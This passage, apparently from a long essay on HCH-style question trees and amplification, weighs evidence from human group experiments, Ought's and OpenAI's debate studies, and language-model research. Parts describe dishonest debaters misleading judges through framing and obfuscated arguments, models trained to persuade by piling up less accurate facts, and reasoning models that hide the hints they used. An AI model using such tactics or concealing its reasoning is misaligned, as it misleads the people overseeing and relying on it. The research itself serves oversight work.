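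Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth relied too heavily on experience with existing institutions. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organisations to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Companies also run short of people to coordinate the work, whereas HCH has unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups where about twenty people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

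Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but often spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They then replaced most of the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid, and the negotiations largely stopped. So honest, considerate people can still have trouble coordinating, but a simple procedure can sometimes remove most of that trouble.

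Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought such procedures gave trees of AI systems an advantage over companies, because a company has to train every employee in a new procedure, while copies of one system only have to learn it once. Wentworth found this convincing, but thought that testing such procedures on humans should then be a high priority. He had also cited Ought's disappointing experiment with programmers who worked in ten-minute relays. Shah had predicted beforehand that ten minutes would be too short, and was more hopeful about thirty.

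Wentworth's examples count most against mixed trees, where different people hold the knowledge a decision requires. In a single-person tree, every copy starts with everything Hugh knows, so the copies' knowledge differs only as they learn different things from their work. In a long project, though, what they learn from their work may be most of the knowledge that matters.

Like Christiano, Wentworth worried that a very large tree would favour the messages that spread best, whether or not they were true. In his example, a node far down the tree returns a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, instead of an answer to its question. A tree could therefore still pass on alarming arguments even if it lost careful ones.

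When Wentworth imagined copies of himself in HCH, he thought they would politely refuse to work that way. He expected them to do well if they could form small teams and discuss problems on a forum. Letting them do this would recover much of the lost reasoning, but also bring back the conversations the tree was supposed to replace.

### What Christiano would give up

Christiano accepted Dai's point about translation but proposed "to go on breaking tasks down anyway". Translation quality would fall, and after enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He called the person in such a system an "impoverished overseer", who could respond only to the billion most common questions.

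The tree could consult people outside it, such as a translator. Christiano thought the benefits of doing so would have to be weighed against the risks, but that this was at least a separate problem from training the system. Dai replied that the same difficulty returns, because a translator who receives only small pieces can't use her skill either, while reading the whole text may corrupt her and affect the answers she gives the tree. For moral judgment, the outside expert on what Hugh values is Hugh himself, so consulting the expert would mean having him read the farmer's letter after all.

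An expert's record is also an uncertain guide to the answers no one can check. Suppose the tree can check some of Ramanujan's answers and they are all correct. He may always be right, or he may be right whenever someone can check. Both explanations predict the same results, so further checks cannot distinguish them. Christiano suggested relying on the first explanation if it seemed more likely from the start. A commenter worried that the second might still have a probability of almost 50%. The second explanation is far-fetched for an honest mathematician, but a persuader might tell the truth about everything the town can check in order to deceive it about something else.

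Christiano's main question was whether the impoverished overseer is universal, meaning that enough copies could reach any level of reasoning without getting stuck. He did not mean that they could solve every problem. They might lack knowledge that individual people have but still be able to go out and learn.

Universality is easy to achieve in the narrow sense of being able to run any computer program. That takes only a few simple rules, and a table with 10⁸ entries has room for far more. But someone still has to choose the program, and eric_langlois expected attackers to exploit the ability to run any program. Christiano needed the nodes to find good ways of reasoning on their own, without also finding harmful ones. If his approach worked at all, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use a small set of reasoning steps that people understand, and a 50% chance that it would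 use a messier set learned from humans.

Christiano assumed that a question tree would need only a fixed multiple of the resources of any process it had to keep up with. One commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how a system like Ramanujan reasoned before it could reproduce the reasoning, and that the resources needed for this could grow much faster.

Christiano described a game about images, inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, as evidence that small pieces can replace a skill that seems indivisible. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first supports this with a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After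 three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could classify the picture by following the same claims in reverse.

A 256-by-256-pixel picture has 65,536 pixels. If each exchange halves the area in dispute, the debaters reach a single pixel after sixteen exchanges. A tree that works upwards has no opponent to locate the mistake, so it may have to cover much more of the picture.

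Dai thought the game worked only when people could say what distinguishes the possible answers. He suggested using photographs of two people who look alike. Their friends could reliably tell them apart but might not be able to name any difference, so an honest debater would not know which claim to make.

OpenAI tested a simpler version in which the debaters see a whole image and take turns revealing single pixels to a judge who sees nothing else. Every pixel is genuine, so a dishonest debater can mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an improved version in which the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. The original experiment compared debate only with a random choice of pixels, while the new one compares it with consultancy, where no opponent argues for another answer. This can help separate the benefit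 of having an opponent from the benefit of seeing well-chosen pixels.

### Wide messages or narrow ones

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answers to some of his objections seemed to make other difficulties worse. He could not see a "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that would make the whole scheme work.

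The length of messages is one of these variables. Christiano guesses that reading becomes unsafe somewhere between ten and 38 words, but the farmer's letter is several hundred words long. If he is even roughly right, any limit that lets Hugh read the letter is too long to be safe. Long messages give the town Hugh's judgment, but they also expose him to persuasion by the building firm's report. Shortening them may remove most of the report's persuasive force, but the town's answer then depends more on the tree's rules than on Hugh's judgment.

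Saunders thought a high-bandwidth tree might still be useful for limited tasks over a limited time, while people looked for something more secure. He also pointed out that if people can't solve a problem by dividing it into large pieces, they won't solve it by dividing it into small ones. So if people with fifteen minutes each fail at a task in an experiment, that is evidence against both kinds of tree, but if they succeed, a tree of ten-word messages could still fail.

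## Experiments with people: does less discussion mean less undue influence?

Long before anyone proposed HCH, psychologists compared groups that talk with groups that don't. Some kept people in separate rooms, some let people exchange only numbers, and some put one person at the centre of a network. A question tree has all of these features, but none of these psychologists split a question and passed the parts down. Their experiments are relevant to the fluent speaker's influence at the dam meeting and to whether isolation or short messages would reduce it, but they don't test framing power.

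### Who gets heard in a discussion

In 2009 Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff published a study of dominant people in small teams. In one part, which dvm360's *Speak up-or forever fall behind* describes, teams solved problems from old standardised tests and observers then judged who the most competent leaders were. They chose the most outspoken members, even when those members got the answers wrong. Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest* quotes Anderson's figures: the most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, though the two groups were equally competent.

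This looks like rhetorical dominance, since the dominant people knew no more than the others. But the figures measure who spoke and who seemed competent, not how much the teams' answers suffered.

A rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose four people estimate the cost of the dam, and their errors are independent and typically the same size. If all four count equally, the variance of the group's estimate is a quarter of one person's. If the loudest counts for half and the others for a sixth each, it is

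1/4 + 3 × 1/36 = 1/3.

The group is now only as reliable as three people who count equally.

Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments on group polarization in 1986. He found support for both causes Sunstein gave, but the arguments people heard tended to have the larger effect. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, contrasts polarization with an older experiment by Muzafer Sherif. People in that experiment said aloud how far a point of light had moved but did not discuss it, and their estimates drifted towards the middle. So a group may converge when people only hear each other's positions, but can become more extreme when they argue about them.

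Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that expressing a view repeatedly also made people more extreme. They varied how often each member of a group talked about an issue and how often he or she heard the others talk about it. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments.

A node in a question tree states its answer only once, so there is little chance for repetition to make the answer more extreme. But isolating nodes from each other doesn't correct for one-sided arguments, which Isenberg thought mattered more than comparison with others.

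Discussion sometimes brings opposing camps closer together. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 students, in which each group contained two opposing camps. It reports that discussion led to a "massive" narrowing of the gap between the camps, and only a small shift of the usual kind towards an extreme. The gap narrowed less on popular topics, presumably because both camps had already heard the arguments. If the farmers upstream and the families on the flood plain all come to the dam meeting, their views might end up closer together than those of isolated nodes ever would.

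### Exchanging numbers instead of speeches

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested a way to get a group forecast without a meeting, called the Delphi method. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes its three basic features. People answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send back a statistical summary so that everyone can revise their answers, and a statistic such as the median serves as the group's answer. In a Delphi version of the dam meeting, each resident would write down an estimate of the cost, see the middle estimate and the spread, and then estimate again. In most of RAND's experiments, the answers moved closer together from round to round.

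Agreement is easy to produce, so the methods should be compared on accuracy. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports further experiments in which face-to-face discussion more often than not made a group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback more often than not improved them. This directly supports limiting exchange, though "more often than not" allows for many exceptions. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), by another RAND author, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and advised people not to use it until someone had properly tested its principles.

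Gustafson and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in 1973. Their groups estimated more accurately after talking than individuals did alone, and written feedback did not improve accuracy. Becker (2018) points out in a dissertation reviewing this work, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, that the individuals answered only once while the groups did the task several times. Practice could account for some of the difference.

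Becker also describes an experiment that separates the effect of people's answers from the effect of seeing them. Solomon Asch had shown that people will give an obviously wrong answer when everyone else gives it. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated his experiment in 1955, once with people who could see each other and once with people who exchanged answers anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous group did so significantly less. So other people's answers alone create some pressure to conform, and being face to face adds to it.

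*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) studied the influence of other people's answers without any discussion. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles and estimated six facts, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border, five times each. Between rounds they saw nothing, the group's average, or everybody's estimates, depending on the question. They could not argue, chat or lead the group, and they earned money only for accuracy.

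Seeing other people's numbers made the students' estimates more similar, but did not make the group's combined estimate significantly more accurate. It also left the true value closer to the edge of the range of estimates and made the students more confident.

An identity helps to explain how this can happen:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates.

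Suppose a dam will cost 9 million, and three residents guess 6, 9 and 15 million. In each round, every resident moves their guess halfway towards the group's average.

| Round | Estimates (millions) | Squared error of the average | Average squared error of individuals | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 9, 15 | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 8, 9.5, 12.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9, 9.75, 11.25 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

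On the whole, the residents are much better informed by the third round, but their average is still 10 million. An official who saw only the last set of estimates might conclude that the dam could not cost less than 9 million, and after one more round even the true figure would lie outside the range. Becker notes that a later analysis of the Zurich data found that individuals had become more accurate. The exchange therefore helps a student who wants a better estimate, but it can mislead an outsider who takes agreement as a sign of certainty.

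A parent in a question tree is outside the group. If it asks three isolated nodes for the same figure, it can use the spread of their answers to judge how uncertain they are. Isolation has this advantage mainly in mixed trees, because the nodes need to make different mistakes. Copies of Hugh with the same evidence would make much the same mistake, so the variance would be close to zero and the group's error almost as large as one copy's.

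The Zurich experiment also shows that the result depends heavily on how a parent combines the answers. The students' first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, about fourteen times the true figure of 184, because a few estimates were enormous. The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues removed four estimates as "fun moves", including attempts to see how far the group's mean would rise. A persuader could distort a parent's average in the same way, by giving one huge number.

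### One person at the centre

In an earlier study, *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether it matters who sees whose estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Those in networks then saw their neighbours' average estimate and revised their own, and did this twice.

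In half of the networks, every person had four neighbours. In the other half, one randomly chosen person was the only neighbour of each of the other 39. The remaining participants formed control groups and revised their estimates alone. The errors below are for each group's average estimate, in standard deviations of people's first estimates.

| Condition | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
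| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One centre, whose estimate pointed towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One centre, whose estimate pointed away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The equal networks improved in 12 of 13 trials. They seem to have done so because people with accurate estimates changed them less. A person who gives weight α to their own estimate and the rest to the neighbours' average moves to

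α × own estimate + (1 − α) × neighbours' average.

If accurate people have a higher α, they change their estimates less while others move towards them, so the whole group moves towards the truth even if nobody recognises who the experts are. This result is encouraging for short messages, since the participants exchanged only numbers. Becker's simulations suggest that the improvement in the Zurich experiment may have been too small to detect with groups of twelve.

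In the networks with a centre, the group followed the person in that position. This led the group towards the truth on 30 of the 57 questions and away from it on 27. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, so these networks showed no reliable improvement. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, later called centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds.

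A tree's top node is in a slightly different position from Becker's centre. The centre did damage because 39 people saw its estimate and moved towards it, whereas the nodes below a tree's top node receive questions. "What would the dam cost?" gives them no estimate to move towards, but "Is the dam going to cost more than 20 million?" supplies a figure. Neutral wording would remove much of the danger that Becker and colleagues measured.

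The top node still has the power to write the answer, and the experiment gives a little evidence about this too. The people at the centre saw the average estimate of the other 39, and their own error fell from 0.98 to 0.78. That is still slightly worse than the error of 0.69 or 0.70 that would have come from averaging the first estimates in the other conditions.

People generally gave too much weight to their own estimates. About five out of six first revisions fell between the person's own estimate and their neighbours' average, and in those cases people gave their own estimate 63% of the weight. The participants did not know how many people an average represented, so a top node with that information might give its own estimate less weight. But if every parent in a tree gave its own estimate 63% of the weight, a figure from three levels down would get only 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%,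 of the weight at the top. This applies only when the parents already have their own estimate of the figure. Node B had no estimate of the number of floods, so it used the answer "Nine" unchanged.

The town might do better by choosing the top node carefully instead of at random. This would have been difficult for Becker's questions, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were about 0.04 and 0.03). Few people are experts on both calories and hats, but some engineers are experts on dams, so the town can probably do somewhat better. It should still be wary of choosing someone because they were right about something else.

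In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq and Rahimian (2022) reanalysed earlier experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of centralizing influence depended on where the first estimates lay, and that a dominant person could help when the crowd's average was biased.

The same idea may explain why Dalkey and Gustafson disagreed about discussion. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020), discussion works like a network with a centre, because people can gain influence by being persuasive or talkative. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the most influential speaker is effectively a random member of the group. The chance that this person pulls the group toward the truth is then the share of members whose estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth.

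Suppose five residents put the cost of the dam at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20 million, which averages 10 million. If the truth is 9 million, four of the five are on the same side of the average as the truth, and a discussion will probably help. If the truth is 15 million, only the resident who said 20, who could well be the surveyor, is on the same side as the truth, and a discussion will probably hurt. The rule doesn't cover cases where a speaker drags the group past the truth, and nobody can apply it in advance without some idea of where the truth lies. Still, Becker and his co-authors found that discussion helped on some questions and hurt on others, while exchanging numbers had a steadier effect. Someone who mainly fears a very bad result has reason to prefer exchanging numbers.

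### What people gain by talking

People who exchange only numbers can't explain their answers to each other. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) had an audience of 5,180 people answer general-knowledge questions, first alone and then in discussion groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of as few as four groups gave a better estimate than averaging the thousands of individual answers. Becker notes that Navajas and colleagues did not test groups that exchanged only written figures. But they surveyed the participants afterwards and found that giving arguments was an important part of the discussions.

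In their design, people argued freely at their own table but had no influence on other tables, so a fluent speaker could win over at most four people. The two hundred residents at the dam meeting could do the same by sitting at forty tables of five. These tables would resemble the small teams that Wentworth expected copies of himself to ask for, and nobody would have to work from ten-word messages.

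How much discussion helps a group also depends on who has influence. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) concludes that groups do well when their most skilled members have the most influence, and poorly otherwise. In its simulations, averaging separate answers beat discussion when the members were about equally skilled. Copies of one person are equally skilled, but they also share the same errors, so averaging their answers would also achieve very little.

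Discussion works best on problems whose answer people can recognise once someone explains it. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) used a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides might show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could.

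Only 9% of the students who worked alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six. If 9% of people can solve it alone, a group of that size has about a 40% chance of including one of them. So some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start, rather than just copying their best member. The 40% is a rough estimate because the sample was small (32 individuals and 20 groups), but the gap between 9% and 75% is unlikely to be due to chance.

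A question tree may not do as well as a group here. The decisive point is short enough for a tree, since "Would a vowel behind the 7 break the rule?" has nine words and the answer is "Yes." But somebody has to think of asking it, and a person who is content with E and 4 has no reason to. In a group, another member can interrupt, whereas the copies in a single-person tree will tend to be content with the same wrong answer.

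Isolation helps more when people are still looking for a solution. Becker points out that two mediocre solutions, unlike two estimates, can't be averaged into a good one. A town couldn't protect itself by building half a dam and half of a higher river bank, for example. He cites a model by David Lazer and Allan Friedman in which groups that share ideas too efficiently settle early on a mediocre solution, while a less connected group keeps searching. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* argues from an experiment that a centralized network can also help with such problems. A group that has to explore may gain from having a centre that spreads its judgments widely and edges where people can't learn from each other directly, though both are usually considered drawbacks. So a town might isolate its residents while they look for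 alternatives to the dam, then bring them together to compare what they found.

For contested values, the best evidence for discussion is still Fishkin and Luskin's deliberative polls. But those groups had trained moderators and balanced material, so the polls provide little evidence that discussion works in an ordinary town meeting.

### Facts as a means of persuasion

Experiments with AI systems suggest that a persuader may do better with information than with charm or emotion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. The successful methods worked largely by getting the models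 to make more factual claims. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

In a question tree, a ten-word limit on answers would hinder a persuader that depends on piling up facts, because each answer has room for only one or two. A separate node could also look up each fact, which is much easier than checking whether a speech was fair. But a tree exists to collect facts, and a parent that asks forty questions will read forty claims. If the building firm's report lies behind all of them, the parent still receives a pile of facts from a single source, spread across many short answers.

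Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a single written message of about 200 words. The conversations were roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive, so removing the back-and-forth seems to reduce a persuader's influence. But even a 200-word message is far above Christiano's danger range. They did not test messages of ten or twenty words, or a cap on how quickly the models could reply. The experiments with Delphi and networks limited people to numbers, which leave no room for an argument. None of these studies tested the lengths that matter most to Christiano's proposal, from a few words to a few dozen.

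### Choosing a format for each part of the dam question

The dam question combines several kinds of question, and the evidence favours a different arrangement for each. To estimate the dam's cost, the town should collect separate written estimates from different people and combine them by a rule fixed in advance. It could let them see each other's figures and revise once, as long as it keeps the first set to judge how uncertain they were. For this kind of question, the evidence supports isolation and short messages but gives no support for a hierarchy, since a single person reading the estimates did no better than simple arithmetic.

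The firm's claim that a flood is overdue is different, because a good explanation can settle it. A small group that discusses the claim is likely to judge it better than the same people working apart. A good explanation might still fit within a ten-word limit, but no experiment shows that people would find it under that limit.

There is no answer to check against when residents judge whether the town may flood eleven farms. An experiment can show that residents changed their minds after hearing the farmers, or changed them less when they read the farmers' case as a line of text, but not which group was under undue influence. The residents who heard the farmers in person may have been carried away, or they may have been the only ones who understood what the town was about to do.

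## Experiments with question trees, human and AI

The closest anyone has come to testing a question tree on people is an experiment about film reviews, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020). Ought tried to find out whether people who each see a single step of an argument can together tell a true conclusion from a false one.

An Ought employee read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the employee then argued for the claim with several subclaims, each with short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, looked for quotations that would undermine the argument.

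The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and the opposing quotations, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. For comparison, other judges saw the claim alone, or the claim with a few quotations and no subclaims.

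| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. With the full arguments, the judges scored higher and accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Critics of splitting arguments into small pieces would expect a tree to keep out bad arguments but lose most of the good ones too.

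Ought partly chose the balance between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. It cared most about keeping false claims out, and it set the pass mark after seeing the data. For the full arguments, a step failed if roughly its most doubtful judge gave it less than a 23% chance. With a milder rule, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. Another rule lowered accuracy to 55%. Ought called the results brittle and could not say whether the full arguments really did better than the quotations alone.

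The strict rule worked because the judges disagreed so much. They were inclined to believe what they read, and their average judgment was usually above 50% even for claims that the experts had written as false. The rule protected against this by relying on the one judge who had doubts. A tree made up of copies of a single person may have no such doubter, because the copies tend to agree.

### What the judges missed

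Ought varied how far the argument was divided but kept the judges isolated throughout. No judge read or discussed a whole argument, so the experiment can't show whether judging steps separately is better than ordinary reading. It does come close to testing a biased decomposer, because the people who wrote the false claims knew they were false and chose subclaims and quotations to support them.

Under the milder rule, judges accepted nine false claims, eight of them partly because they overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but none connected the two. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic view of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because objections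 had to be quotations from the review, and quoting a text can't show that something is missing from it.

The 200-character limit also caused problems. Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, supported by quotations calling them "rich kids" and "brats". A reader of the whole review would learn that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered through the text and could not be quoted within the limit.

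True claims failed for similar reasons. One review has a paragraph describing the humiliations of a woman called Ruth, including a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does. Hugh would have the same difficulty with the farmer's letter if he received it one line at a time.

A partisan in a real tree would have advantages that the people arguing for false claims in Ought's experiments lacked. An opponent who had read the whole review examined every argument they made, whereas nobody checks the questions that node B asks about floods. On the other hand, Ought's experiments used small arguments about easy texts, and a large tree would give its honest members more room to explain themselves. Ought hoped that the results would improve if objectors could use their own words and arguments could go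 several levels deeper.

### How misleading debaters took control

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran into a related problem with debates, which they describe in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means available. A typical puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts.

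At first the debaters could write more or less what they liked. The judges were clever and motivated and spent about an hour on each debate, but they could not reliably pick the right answer. The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of an iceberg varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then demanded an explanation of something else.

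Dishonest debaters also tended to break the problem down in the wrong way and then make individually true claims that led to the wrong answer within that framework. If they did this well, the honest debater spent the rest of the debate attacking the framework instead of offering a better one, which seemed to go badly. Barnes and colleagues report these patterns as observations and don't count how often they happened.

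This example of framing power is the best direct evidence that someone can mislead a careful judge by dividing a question. In the debate, the dishonest debater had to win control of the framework against an opponent's resistance, whereas whoever is at the top of the dam tree has that control from the start.

The team responded with rules that gave the debate more structure:

- both debaters present an argument at the same time, in two to four claims and no more than 250 characters;
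- each then objects to the other's argument, and the other accepts or challenges each objection;
- one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last round;
- a debater can question a copy of the opponent as the opponent was at an earlier point, and show the judge the answer.

The simultaneous start keeps either side from setting the framework, because neither can build its case around the other's. The later rounds stop a debater from changing the subject. The town might ask two people to divide the dam question before seeing each other's lists, so that one could list higher river banks even if the other did not.

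The copies are there because the 250-character limit makes it hard to refer to anything precisely, and a dishonest debater can exploit the vagueness. Suppose the debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to ten, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Asked about the first group, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5; asked about the second, 5 and 7. Each answer makes sense by itself, but together they count the 5 twice. If the opponent can ask an earlier copy what "between" means, before the debater knows which group will be attacked, the debater has to settle on one meaning.

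Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team used approximations, such as two teammates who could not communicate. The team thought the rule helped in practice, but it did not help against arguments with a flaw that neither debater could locate. This difficulty was later called the problem of obfuscated arguments.

A later experiment measured the effect of hearing both sides, without dividing the question. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions with the help of a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These people did better on questions where the model was wrong, but they had no overall advantage. The first result matters most to people who expect their adviser to mislead them, and the second to people who mostly get good advice.

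### From human judges to language models

Ought did not continue with film reviews. At a public question session some years later, Ought explained that choosing a task had been about as hard as choosing a method. Its researchers could have broken down questions about essays, school exams, films or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the method was bad or the task was too complicated. They also doubted that their findings would apply to anything people wanted to do.

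Ought therefore looked for real uses, first in forecasting and then in Elicit, an assistant it built to find and summarise academic papers. Elicit still used question trees. To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, it might ask whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos. At the bottom of the tree, a language model reads one paragraph and reports whether it says there was a placebo.

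*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's developers arrived at such divisions. A developer starts with a simple division, runs it on papers where the right answers are known, finds the step that went wrong, and divides that step further or repairs it another way. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on descriptions of placebos, from 53% to 70% on whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language processing papers.

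These large gains count against the view that division mostly destroys good reasoning. But the developers always had the right answers, so they could see when a division was bad and change it. The town cannot do this with the dam until the dam is built. The developers also had no reason to want a particular answer, and nobody tested what a developer with such a reason could have achieved.

Good answers to the subquestions do not guarantee a good answer to the original question either. Reppert and colleagues cite an experiment by Ofir Press and colleagues, who looked at questions for which a language model had answered every subquestion correctly. The model still got about 40% of these questions wrong. Later models may combine answers better, but a parent that receives three correct answers about the dam still has to combine them correctly.

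At the question session, someone asked Ought whether Elicit might help people find support for what they already believed. Ought had added a feature that looks for papers with different conclusions, which helps people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident. For people who want one-sided evidence, Ought expected Elicit to be no more useful in the long run than other search tools. A partisan at the top of a question tree is in the same position as those people.

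In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's technology to a new company and moved most of its staff there. Christiano was one of the three board members who made the decision. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, and it does not appear to have run the larger trees with human judges that it had hoped for.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

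Researchers can use language models to test isolation on its own, because a model has no information about a conversation except the text it receives, called its context. A model that answers a subquestion in a fresh context has no access to the original question or anything else the person wrote.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step in ordinary prose, known as chain of thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in the same context. In the third, it wrote subquestions, answered each in a separate context, and then combined the answers.

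They also tested what happened when the person asking suggested a wrong answer and added that they were curious to hear the model's opinion. In another test, they planted a mistake in the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there.

| Method | Accuracy | Fall after a wrong suggestion | Answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
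| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

The second and third methods both divide the question, and they differ mainly in whether the model answers the parts in separate contexts. Dividing the question within one context left the model more open to the suggestion than chain of thought did. Answering in separate contexts cut the damage by two thirds. So the protection in this experiment came from the separate contexts.

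Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points. This was partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and then asked them again in the same form. Earlier criticisms of question trees had raised this kind of problem.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often someone tries to mislead the model. Suppose a share p of questions come with a wrong suggestion and the rest come with none. Chain of thought and separate contexts then do equally well when

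86.0 − 21.3p = 81.8 − 9.2p,

which gives p = 4.2/12.1, or about 0.35. If more than a third of the questions carry a wrong suggestion, separate contexts are more accurate. Below that, the town would get more right answers by letting one model read everything. Correct suggestions would move the balance further towards chain of thought, since it seems to follow suggestions more readily.

The remaining fall of 9.2 points probably arose at the top of the tree, because the model that wrote the subquestions and combined the answers had read the suggestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected isolation to help only if the subquestions did not pass the suggestion on. If a resident writes "I think we need this dam", an agreeable decomposer might ask "How much will the town lose without a dam?" The node below is not shown the resident's opinion, but it answers a question that the opinion shaped.

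This makes the experiment a mild test of a biased decomposer, because nobody instructed the model to divide questions misleadingly. A model that tried to mislead could put the wrong answer into every subquestion. The protection also varied with the kind of bias. When the researchers gave the model examples in which the right answer was always "A", all three methods resisted the bias about equally well.

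The last column of the table bears on both how faithful a model's reasoning is and how easily someone could change its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were mainly interested in faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning that produced its answer. If a planted mistake changes the answer, the model must have been relying on the written steps, so an inspector can learn from checking them. But that reliance also lets someone change the answer by planting a mistake. With separate contexts, one bad step changed the answer a third of the time.

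All of these figures describe one model from 2023, and the exact trade-off between protection and accuracy is now out of date. The problem the researchers were trying to solve has persisted in newer models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions for models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues did not test whether separate contexts would have kept the hints out.

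### Faulty members in groups of language models

Language models can also mislead one another when no user is misleading them. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn and colleagues (2025) had models discuss questions openly over several rounds. Accuracy sometimes fell over the rounds, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often gave up a right answer after reading another model's reasoning for a wrong one. This is close to what people fear about the dam meeting, although none of these models was trying to win.

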